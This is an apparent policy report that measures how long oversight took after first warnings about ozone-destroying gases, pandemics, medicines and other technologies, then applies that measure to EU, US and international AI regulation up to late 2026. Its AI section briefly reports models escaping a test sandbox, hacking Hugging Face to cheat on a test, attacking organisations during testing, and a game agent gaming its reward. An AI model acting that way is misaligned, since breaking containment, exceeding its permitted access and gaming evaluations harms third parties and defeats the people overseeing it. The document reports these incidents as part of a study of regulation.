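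### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly break down near the ground, so they drift upwards until ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine (Cl) then reacts with ozone (O₃):

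Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, so the paper's warning, like the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, was based on reasoning rather than observed harm. The American National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory in 1976, and the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, but other countries did much less. Manufacturers disputed the science, and CFCs had many uses besides spray cans.

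Countries began to negotiate in 1982 under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban CFC spray cans, as they had mostly done already. The European Community preferred a limit on production capacity, which its factories were not close to reaching. Each side wanted a rule that it already largely met, and they did not agree on one. The Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985 therefore contained no limits. It committed its members to do research and share information, and set out how they could add binding protocols later.

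On 16 May 1985, eight weeks after Vienna, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Their paper came too late to explain why countries signed the framework treaty, but the ozone hole may well explain why the next step was quicker. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required richer countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs from July 1989 and halve it by 1999. The freeze came about 15 years after the 1974 paper.

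Monitoring mattered a great deal because the British had measured ozone at the same station since 1957, long before anyone suspected CFCs, and could show that the low readings were new. An American satellite had recorded the same fall, but the software had flagged the readings as probable errors. But monitoring did not establish the cause before the treaty was signed. Scientists flew research aircraft into the hole in August and September 1987, and two weeks after the signing they announced strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was responsible. The negotiators had relied mainly on the general theory and on forecasts of future loss.

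The measurements also later helped with enforcement. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although no country had reported making it. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities took action.

The Vienna Convention probably saved some time, since the countries had already agreed on a forum and a plan to resume talks. But a framework treaty does not guarantee a strong protocol. Countries signed a similar convention on climate change in 1992 and added binding targets for richer countries in 1997, yet world emissions kept rising.

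The Montreal Protocol created the market for CFC substitutes, although people often say it succeeded because the chemical company DuPont already had profitable ones. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if the market justified the expense. It did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, six months after the protocol was signed, and large factories for the main new refrigerant opened around 1990. Still, knowing that substitutes were possible made the treaty easier to accept.

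The adjustable targets may have been the most valuable part of the design. The protocol's members can tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote, and the change then binds all of them without each parliament having to ratify it. OSHA had no similarly quick way to tighten its exposure limits. The original 1987 cuts would have let chlorine in the atmosphere keep rising, but negotiators could accept them because strengthening them did not require a new treaty. In 1990 the members agreed to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for richer countries to 1996.

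The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out and gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990, its members agreed to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. Every UN member had joined the protocol by 2009, and countries have now ended about 99 per cent of their use of the listed chemicals.

### The same conditions in a pandemic

Five conditions might explain why some disasters lead quickly to a treaty: a trusted international body already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests are aligned, and a solution is ready. The Covid-19 pandemic is a good test because it met some of these conditions better than Chernobyl did. The World Health Organization (WHO) had existed since 1948, and the virus reached almost every country.

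| | Notification treaty | Nuclear safety convention | Montreal Protocol | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing body | IAEA | IAEA | UNEP | WHO |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Not fully | Disputed |
| Harm across borders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aligned interests | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Ready solution | Guidelines | Standards | Partly | Partly |
| Time from alarm | 6 months to force | 10½ years to force | 2 years 4 months to signing | 5 years 4 months to adoption |

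The times are measured from the Chernobyl explosion, the ozone hole paper and the WHO's declaration of an international emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020. WHO members agreed to negotiate a treaty only in December 2021. They missed their deadline of May 2024 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after the United States had left the talks. They postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing samples of dangerous microbes and the vaccines made from them, and aimed to finish it by May 2026. Countries could not sign the agreement until members adopted the annex, and the agreement needed 60 ratifications to come into force.

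Having an existing body was therefore not enough, as the safety convention had already suggested. Knowing the cause seems less important than one might expect. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had explained the ozone hole. The argument over whether the coronavirus came from animals or a laboratory damaged relations between China and the United States, but the main disputes in the treaty talks were about money, technology and vaccines. Poorer countries did not want to share samples freely and then wait for vaccines, as many had during Covid-19. Richer countries with large drug industries resisted duties to share technology. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers are expected to make a fifth of their pandemic vaccines, medicines and tests available to the WHO, at least half of it donated.

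Aligned interests fit the results best, but this condition is the hardest to judge in advance. Once governments have signed a treaty, it is easy to say that their interests were aligned. A treaty's requirements are easier to observe beforehand, and they explain much of the difference between the two nuclear treaties.

It also makes the pandemic record look less poor. Since 2007 the WHO's International Health Regulations have required countries to report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. This rule is the closest equivalent to the Chernobyl notification treaty. WHO members adopted it in May 2005, about two years after the outbreak of SARS, another coronavirus disease. They too had started early, asking for a revision of the old regulations in 1995. By 2020 governments had agreed on the easier duty, to warn one another. The Pandemic Agreement had to deal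 with sharing scarce vaccines, which few governments will promise to send abroad while their own citizens are waiting.

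## How long the delays were overall, and whether preparation caused the short ones

Thirteen cases led to working oversight of at least part of the problem, but the nuclear treaties did not. In each row, "mandate" means the law, treaty or binding condition that the working body relied on.

| Technology | First serious warning | Mandate | Working oversight | Lag in years | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
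| Recombinant DNA research, US | 1974 | 1976 | 1976 | 2 | Set-up |
| Medicines, US | by 1933 | 1938 | 1938 | at least 5 | Mandate |
| Aviation, Britain | 1908 | 1919 | 1919 | 11 | Mandate |
| Ozone-destroying gases, worldwide | 1974 | 1987 | 1989 | 15 | Recognition |
| Military computers, US | 1967 | 1981 | 1984 | 17 | Mandate |
| Online safety, Britain | 2008 | 2023 | 2025 | 17 | Mandate |
| Aviation, US | 1908 | 1926 | 1927 | 19 | Recognition |
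| IVF, Britain | 1971 | 1990 | 1991 | 20 | Recognition |
| Asbestos factories, Britain | 1906 | 1901 (older Act) | 1932 | 26 | Recognition |
| Personal data, EU | 1970 | 1995 | 1998 | 28 | Mandate |
| Steamboat boilers, US | 1817 | 1852 | 1853 | 36 | Mandate |
| Leaded petrol, US | 1925 | 1970 | 1973 | 48 | Recognition |
| Medicines, Britain | 1914 | 1968 | 1971 | 57 | Recognition |

The thirteen lags range from 2 to 57 years, with a median of 19. Seven of them fall between 15 and 28 years. Several of the dates are uncertain, but correcting any one lag could move the median no lower than 17 years and no higher than 20. The figure for American medicines is a minimum, because Congress had been considering drug bills since 1879.

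The lag for British medicines rises to 76 years if it is counted until the government finished checking older drugs. According to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*, the 1968 Act took effect in 1971 but applied only to new drugs. Thousands of older ones stayed in use without review, including Primodos, a hormone pregnancy test suspected of causing birth defects. In 1975 a European directive led the government to set up a committee to check the old drugs, and the committee finished in 1990.

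Recognition was the longest stage in six cases and mandate in another six, although the division into stages is less certain than the total delays. For example, if the 1914 proposal for a British medicines regulator counts as official acceptance, most of the delay in that case moves to the mandate stage. Set-up was much shorter, taking no more than about three years from mandate to working oversight in every case except asbestos, where the legal power already existed. If every oversight body had been ready on the day it could first act, the median delay would have been about 18 years instead of 19.

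### Starting from the first disaster

Many people would measure the delay from the first disaster the public heard about, because politicians rarely feel much pressure before then. Nine of the thirteen cases had such a disaster or a near equivalent, such as Nellie Kershaw's death for asbestos and the discovery of the Antarctic hole for the ozone layer.

| Case | Disaster | Years from warning | Years from disaster |
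|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, US | Elixir deaths, 1937 | at least 5 | under 1 |
| Ozone-destroying gases | Ozone hole, 1985 | 15 | 4 |
| Online safety, Britain | Molly Russell case, 2019 | 17 | 6 |
| Asbestos factories, Britain | Nellie Kershaw, 1924 | 26 | 8 |
| Medicines, Britain | Thalidomide, 1961 | 57 | 10 |
| Aviation, Britain | Selfridge's death, 1908 | 11 | 11 |
| Aviation, US | Selfridge's death, 1908 | 19 | 19 |
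| Steamboat boilers, US | *Aetna*, 1824 | 36 | 29 |
| Leaded petrol, US | Factory deaths, 1924 | 48 | 49 |
| Median | | 19 | 10 |

Counting from the disaster instead of the first serious warning cuts the median for the same nine cases almost in half. The British medicines case moves most, from the slowest to a fairly ordinary one. Both medians are correct, but only the time from the warning includes the years when officials could have acted on evidence alone. The time from the disaster mostly measures how fast a government moves once voters are upset.

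The later start also excludes recombinant DNA, IVF, military computers and personal data, which had no comparable disaster. Their lags were 2, 20, 17 and 28 years, so the lack of a disaster did not obviously slow oversight, but four cases are too few to be sure.

### Unfinished, famous and missing cases

A list of completed delays makes delays look shorter than they are. It leaves out those still running, and slow cases are more likely than quick ones to be unfinished. For example, the EU's security rules for connected products do not fully apply until December 2027, so as of December 2026 we know only that the lag since the 2014 warning exceeds twelve years.

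Leaving out unfinished cases can lower the median considerably. The same table made at the end of 1950 would have had five finished cases, with a median of 19 years. It would have left out leaded petrol and British medicines, which had waited 25 and 36 years by then and still had no working oversight. Those two became the slowest cases of all, and adding their final lags raises the median for the seven cases to 26 years. Survival analysis handles this problem by counting an unfinished case as still waiting up to the last date known. Treating the EU's product rules this way leaves the present median at 19 years, but only because they are the one unfinished case among fourteen.

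The famous cases may also be unrepresentative. Historians have written a great deal about asbestos, but they have little to write about when officials deal with a danger promptly. The median also depends on the choice of country. Sweden had a data protection inspectorate about three years after the 1970 warning, while the EU as a whole took 28. Replacing the EU with Sweden in the table would lower the median to 17 years. The hindsight objection to the asbestos dates applies to most of the other rows too.

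Some oversight never arrives. The International Atomic Energy Agency never formally appointed the safety inspectors its statute allowed, and the United States still has no general privacy law for business. Adding these two cases to the thirteen would raise the median delay only from 19 to 20 years, because a median depends on how many cases are slower, not how much slower they are. An average would be impossible to calculate, since the two delays have no end date. If technologies that never got oversight were as common as those that did, there would be no median either. Nobody has counted how many never did, so 19 years is best read as the typical delay for technologies that eventually got oversight.

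### How long an existing regulator takes

Even an established regulator needs time to respond to each new danger. The best measurements of this delay come from medicines. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched medical databases, textbooks, regulators' websites and World Health Organization lists for drugs that companies or governments had withdrawn since 1950 because of harmful effects. They found 644 withdrawn products and excluded 182, mostly herbal or over-the-counter products and drugs that companies had dropped for commercial reasons.

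For each of the remaining 462 drugs, they recorded the launch year, the year someone first reported the harmful effect, and the year a country first withdrew the drug. The table gives the median number of years, with the range for the middle half of the drugs in brackets.

| Interval | All 462 drugs | 286 drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
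| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

A typical drug stayed on sale for six years after the first report before any country withdrew it, and about a quarter stayed for fifteen years or more. Other countries often took longer or never acted. Only 43 of the drugs left the market worldwide, and 179 left it in just one country.

It is less clear whether regulators became faster. Onakpoya and colleagues conclude that the time from first report to withdrawal did not shorten consistently, and that drugs left the market sooner after launch mainly because doctors reported problems sooner. But they note that from 1985 onwards more than 80 per cent of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half for the whole set. The times for newer drugs look shorter partly because the search ended in 2014, too early to include slow withdrawals of those drugs.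 A drug launched in 2004, for example, could appear in the results only if some country had withdrawn it within about ten years.

Drugs were not withdrawn any faster after the first report of harm when that report came soon after launch. One reason is that the evidence was often weak. In 71 per cent of cases, the best evidence available was case reports, which are doctors' accounts of individual patients and seldom prove that the drug caused the harm.

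Even deaths did not reliably lead to quick withdrawal. An earlier paper by Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015), covered 95 drugs withdrawn at least partly because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, but 38 stayed on sale for more than two years. Doctors first reported a death from the painkiller metamizole in 1952, but no country withdrew it until Norway and Sweden did in 1974. Sweden allowed it again in 1995 and withdrew it a second time in 1999.

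Both studies cover only withdrawn drugs, which make up less than 2 per cent of the drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011. They leave out dangerous drugs still on sale and drugs that regulators rightly kept after a false alarm. They also do not measure how quickly regulators took milder steps, such as adding a warning to the label. The six years are not directly comparable with the 19, because one patient's bad reaction is usually a much weaker signal than a first serious warning. Still, the results suggest that having a regulator removes most of the mandate stage but leaves a good deal of the recognition stage.

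### Did preparation make the difference?

In the three cases with the shortest lags in the main table, a government body already had some power over the people it was going to regulate. NIH paid for the DNA research, the FDA already regulated medicines, and the British government had suspended civil flying during the war. All three cases also had some preparation, but so did several slow ones, including steamboats and personal data.

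An approaching law can also prompt preparation. Ofcom, for example, prepared for online safety because ministers had already said they would probably choose it as the regulator. Simply comparing prepared and unprepared cases would therefore overstate how much time preparation saved, because some of the speed came from political support.

The grades below therefore depend on the closest available comparison. "Strong" means a similar case without the step was much slower. "Moderate" means the comparison favours the step, but something else important also differed. "Weak" means the comparisons conflict or show no gain.

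| Preparatory step | Stage it can shorten | Closest comparison | Evidence that it saved time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus standards | Set-up | OSHA's borrowed rules and its own | Strong |
| Test methods and measurement | Recognition, set-up | Steamboat Acts of 1838 and 1852 | Moderate |
| Existing agency | Mandate, set-up | Thalidomide in the US and Britain | Moderate |
| Emergency powers | Set-up, for one hazard | OSHA and the mine safety agency | Moderate |
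| Waiting draft | Mandate | American drug laws of 1902 and 1938 | Weak |
| Voluntary inspectorate | Set-up | British IVF and British medicines | Weak |

The step with the strongest evidence shortens set-up, which was rarely the slow part. Even a finished set-up can go unused, as happened with Britain's first scheme for age checks on pornography sites.

**Consensus standards.** OSHA adopted its borrowed standards within weeks, while the major rules it wrote itself usually took years. This was partly because Congress had at first let it skip public consultation. The 1989 update of the exposure limits helps separate that effect from the time saved by borrowing. OSHA again used a ready-made list but had to follow the normal procedure, and it still finished faster than with any other major rule. Borrowing saved time in both cases, but a court later threw out the 1989 limits, so the borrowed limits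 survived only when Congress had also relaxed the procedure.

OSHA now describes many of its exposure limits as "outdated and inadequate" for protecting workers' health. Since 1970 it has completed full standards with new limits for only 16 substances, plus standards without such limits for 13 that cause cancer. It publishes newer values from California, a federal research institute and the hygienists' association beside its own limits and recommends that employers consider them, but it can enforce only its own. The association says it does not intend its values as legal standards, because it sets them without considering cost or feasibility.

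This problem was not inevitable. GAO points out that the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards for sources of hazardous air pollutants at least every eight years. Congress could have put a similar clause in OSHA's law. OSHA would still have needed the staff to do the reviews, and the air programme has also been short of money.

**Test methods and measurement.** The two steamboat Acts allow a close comparison, because only the second gave inspectors a pressure test, and explosions fell below the earlier trend only after that. But the second Act also paid inspectors a salary and made them examine engineers, so the test can't explain the whole drop. Good technical advice didn't bring an effective law sooner either, since Congress left nearly all of the Franklin Institute's findings out of the first Act.

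Measurement may do more to help people recognize a harm. Long-running records revealed the ozone hole, whereas the officials who first looked into asbestos had no such records. The comparison is loose, because a gas in the air is easier to track than workers who leave a factory and fall ill years later. Both kinds of work are fairly cheap, and the main risk is that a method goes out of date, as the Pentagon's computer ratings did.

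An existing agency did not guarantee a short delay. After thalidomide, Britain had no drug regulator and passed a new law years later than the United States, which had one. But the United States also had a bill in Congress, so the regulator was not its only advantage. OSHA regulated vinyl chloride quickly but silica slowly, and the two nuclear treaties took very different lengths of time although the same body prepared both.

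An existing agency's limits also carry over to its new job. NIH's quick rules on recombinant DNA, for example, did not bind private companies. An agency's speed also depends on its leaders' priorities. OSHA officials told GAO that the agency's political heads typically stay about three years, and that new ones tend to change its priorities, which often delays rules already under way.

**Emergency powers** can save a lot of time on a single hazard, as they did with vinyl chloride, if a regulator already exists. But courts blocked more than half of OSHA's early emergency standards at least in part, while no one challenged the mine safety agency's. Judges review the mine agency's rules less strictly, so the difference may have little to do with how well either agency prepared.

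A failed emergency rule can leave a long wait for a permanent one. In 1983 OSHA issued an emergency limit for asbestos, but a court blocked it, partly because OSHA was already working on a permanent rule and expected to finish within a year. OSHA issued that rule in June 1986, about two and a half years after the emergency limit. By 2012, according to GAO, the agency had received 23 requests for emergency standards on hazards such as formaldehyde and had generally turned them down. One difficulty is the six-month limit on emergency standards, which leaves OSHA little time to gather the evidence for a permanent rule.

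Congress acted about as quickly after the 1901 deaths, when it had no draft bill, as after the 1937 deaths, when it had one, though the second law was much broader. Thalidomide is weaker evidence that a draft speeds up legislation than it seems. Senator Kefauver's bill was ready when the story broke, but he had helped to break the story. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, he alerted the press to the drug's effects in July 1962 to revive the bill, which was losing momentum. A draft may therefore help because it gives its sponsor a reason to publicise a disaster.

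Early drafts also give opponents a text to weaken. Cavers thought the food and drug industries chose not to kill the 1930s bill outright because another campaign would inevitably follow and lose them more customer goodwill. Instead, they tried to get a law narrow enough to leave their business alone but respectable enough to satisfy the public. The drafters had made this easier by hurrying. Senator Copeland later admitted he had introduced the bill without reading all of it, and Cavers believed some of the changes industry later forced could have been made before Congress returned in January 1934.

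Britain tried voluntary inspectorates for both IVF and medicines before giving regulators legal powers. The IVF regulator took full powers nine months after its Act, but the medicines regulator needed more than two years, even though a voluntary committee had been reviewing new drugs since the mid-1960s. The medicines law covered a much larger industry and, as *Orphans in the Market* notes, required judgements about both the safety and the effectiveness of drugs, so the voluntary committee had no finished system to hand over.

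Neither scheme seems to have led to an earlier law. But both bodies worked for years before the laws took effect and gave patients some protection in that time, which the lag doesn't measure. During those years, a company or clinic that refused to cooperate would have faced no legal penalty.

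## How far AI oversight has come since its first warnings

Until August 2026, no official in Europe or the United States could fine a company for refusing to let the government examine a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). The European Union's AI Office now has that power, but it had not fined anyone by early December 2026, so the lag between warning and oversight has not yet ended for AI. When that lag began is even less certain, because the warnings that could reasonably count as the first were made more than sixty years apart.

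### Which warning came first

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, published the earliest plausible warning about AI in *Science* in May 1960. He argued that a machine that learns may act too fast for people to step in, so they had better be sure that the goal they give it is the one they want. His evidence was a draughts program that had learned to beat Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote it. But Samuel replied in the same journal that September that a machine has no will and can only work out the consequences of what people have put into it. An official who read both articles would have had little reason to act. Like the factory inspectors' remarks on asbestos in 1898, Wiener's article stands out mainly because of what happened later.

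In July 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how AI far more capable than people might escape their control. In an open letter of January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for research on keeping AI safe. Many leading AI researchers signed it, though they had few real examples to cite. OpenAI described one in December 2016. It had trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game, and the program went round in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race.

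In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers were clearly competent, but the statement was too short to include evidence.

Much stronger evidence arrived in July 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had attacked at least three organisations during testing. These were events rather than warnings, but the aviation lags are also measured from an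 event.

| Possible first warning | Date | Time to the EU's enforcement powers, August 2026 | Time to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener's article | May 1960 | 66 years 3 months | 66 years 7 months |
| Bostrom's book | July 2014 | 12 years 1 month | 12 years 5 months |
| Open letter | January 2015 | 11 years 7 months | 11 years 11 months |
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | 3 years 3 months | 3 years 7 months |
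| Models break into real systems | July 2026 | under 1 month | 5 months |

The 2015 letter is probably the fairest starting point. Its signers included people who built AI systems, and although their warning was based on theory, so were the 1974 warnings about recombinant DNA and CFCs. Starting from the 2026 incidents would be misleading, because the EU had passed its AI law two years earlier.

On 1 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. This official recognition came 8 years and 10 months after the 2015 letter, but only about five months after the extinction statement.

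That acceptance held better in some places than in others. At a later summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration.

### Europe's law and its postponement

The EU began writing its AI law before most officials worried about frontier models. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it was mainly concerned with particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, a little over three years after the proposal but only nine months after the Bletchley summit.

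Legislators probably saved time by adding rules for the new models to a bill that was already far advanced. But this also put the whole Act at risk for a few weeks, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models in November 2023.

The duties start in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as harmful manipulation by AI, have applied since February 2025. Duties for companies that make general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The longest list of duties is for "high-risk" systems, which are used in sensitive fields such as hiring or as safety components of products the EU already regulates. The first of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 and the rest a year later.

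The high-risk duties did not start on schedule, because the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law signed on 8 July, moved their two start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that national governments had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

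A company that has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling that model without meeting the rules until it significantly changes the design. This exception may matter less than Britain's similar one for old medicines, because companies update software often.

Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, also criticizes the postponement, arguing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that it only gave Brussels more time. That seems right about the high-risk duties, whose content hardly changed.

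Legislators moved much faster on one harm. In January 2026 the Commission, like Ofcom, opened an investigation of X over sexualised images made with its chatbot, Grok (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The July amendment banned AI systems that make such images of real people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December, eleven months after the investigation opened. It helped that a suitable bill was already in progress, as in the American drug case of 1937, and that few people were willing to defend the practice.

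### American laws and international promises

The US Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. Presidents have instead used executive orders, which they can issue and cancel quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the day he returned to office, and a later president could do the same to the AI order of June 2026. The government has also used export controls against the release of a model, but Congress wrote those controls mainly to keep technology away from foreign rivals, and they contain no safety test that a company could pass.

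The federal bills in circulation differ enormously. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports on a far less restrictive draft that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress, under which the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. After a disaster, Congress would have several proposals to work from, but it would first have to decide what kind of law it wanted.

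Three states have acted in the meantime. California's governor vetoed a strict bill in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the Illinois law very similar to the other two, except that it requires outside audits.

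Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws form a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, since developers operate everywhere. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them an "emerging patchwork". So far the first description fits better, because a company that complies with one law has done most of the work needed to comply with the others. That could change if more states pass laws.

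The penalties are small. In Illinois, only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The audit rule applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so even the larger fine would be less than 0.6 per cent of such a company's yearly revenue. The EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent.

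Governments have promised less to one another. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Sharing alerts is a light duty, much like reporting a nuclear accident.

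Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera (2026) reports in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Independent oversight would require far more of governments than sharing alerts, and the nuclear safety convention suggests that one year is too short.

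### Testers without powers, and powers without standards

The British government founded the first public body for testing frontier models at the time of the Bletchley summit. Now called the AI Security Institute, it has more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 models by the end of 2025. It has no legal right to see any of them, but companies give it close access. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, tested by the institute with their safeguards switched off, broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The government said in July 2024 that it would put legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed such a law.

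The United States announced a similar institute in the same month as the British one. In August 2024, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to models before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Like the British institute, it depends on agreements because no statute lets it demand access to a model.

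The EU's AI Office, which the Commission created in January 2024, has legal powers but fewer testers. Its unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people when the office's powers took effect. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) counts 71 people across that unit and the regulation and compliance unit, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. That would still leave the two units well below the 160 supervisors of general-purpose models that one study recommends by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The 2026 amendment also gave the office more to supervise, including AI systems built into the largest online platforms. A panel of 60 independent experts helps the office, but only as advisers.

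Written standards are the slowest part of the EU's set-up. The Commission asked the two main European standards organisations for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, more than a year before the Act came into force. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one that August. European Parliament Research reports that the first harmonised standard, on quality management for companies, came out in October 2026, nearly three and a half years after the request. The others are still in development.

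In most of the older cases, by contrast, set-up took no more than about three years. If the high-risk duties start in December 2027 as planned, the EU will have needed three years and four months, and four years for the last group. The EU had far fewer existing standards to borrow than OSHA did in 1971. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked for more openness about how the new AI standards are written (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), which is reasonable when private organisations are drafting texts with legal effects.

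For general-purpose models, the Commission has not even requested standards. It relies on a code of practice that independent experts wrote in 2025 and most of the relevant companies have signed. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply with the Act, but following the code doesn't give them that presumption. The code may still be the better choice for now, because officials can revise it more easily than a formal standard, and the rules for testing these models would probably go out of date as fast as the Pentagon's computer ratings did.

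National governments, which will have to supervise most high-risk AI systems, were also late. They were due to tell the Commission in August 2025 which office would be their single contact point, but only 8 of the 27 EU member states had done so by March 2026 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

Illinois will instead require the largest developers, from January 2028, to hire an independent private auditor every year to check that they comply with the state's law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from transparency to verification, because earlier laws mostly relied on what developers wrote about themselves. The auditors will depend for their fees on the companies they audit, as the steamboat inspectors of 1838 did. They also lack a good test. The best-known international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages AI, not whether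 a particular model is dangerous.

Voluntary audits can also be hard for readers to check. The evaluation group METR examined internal data at Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the result. A public inspector with a duty of confidentiality could at least act on evidence it cannot publish.

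### Who can inspect, refuse or fine

The AI Office has had the widest powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

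In a statement on the AI Office's new powers, the European Commission (2026) calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and says this would not change in August. But the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it got its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then and now expected companies to be ready. Developers of the most advanced models got extra questions about how they handle large-scale risks.

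The Hugging Face break-in happened less than two weeks before the powers began. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company's blog post. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes a small-business association that called Europe's response "silence". In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their incidents, including whether they affected any European organisations. Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could open in December or January, but the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

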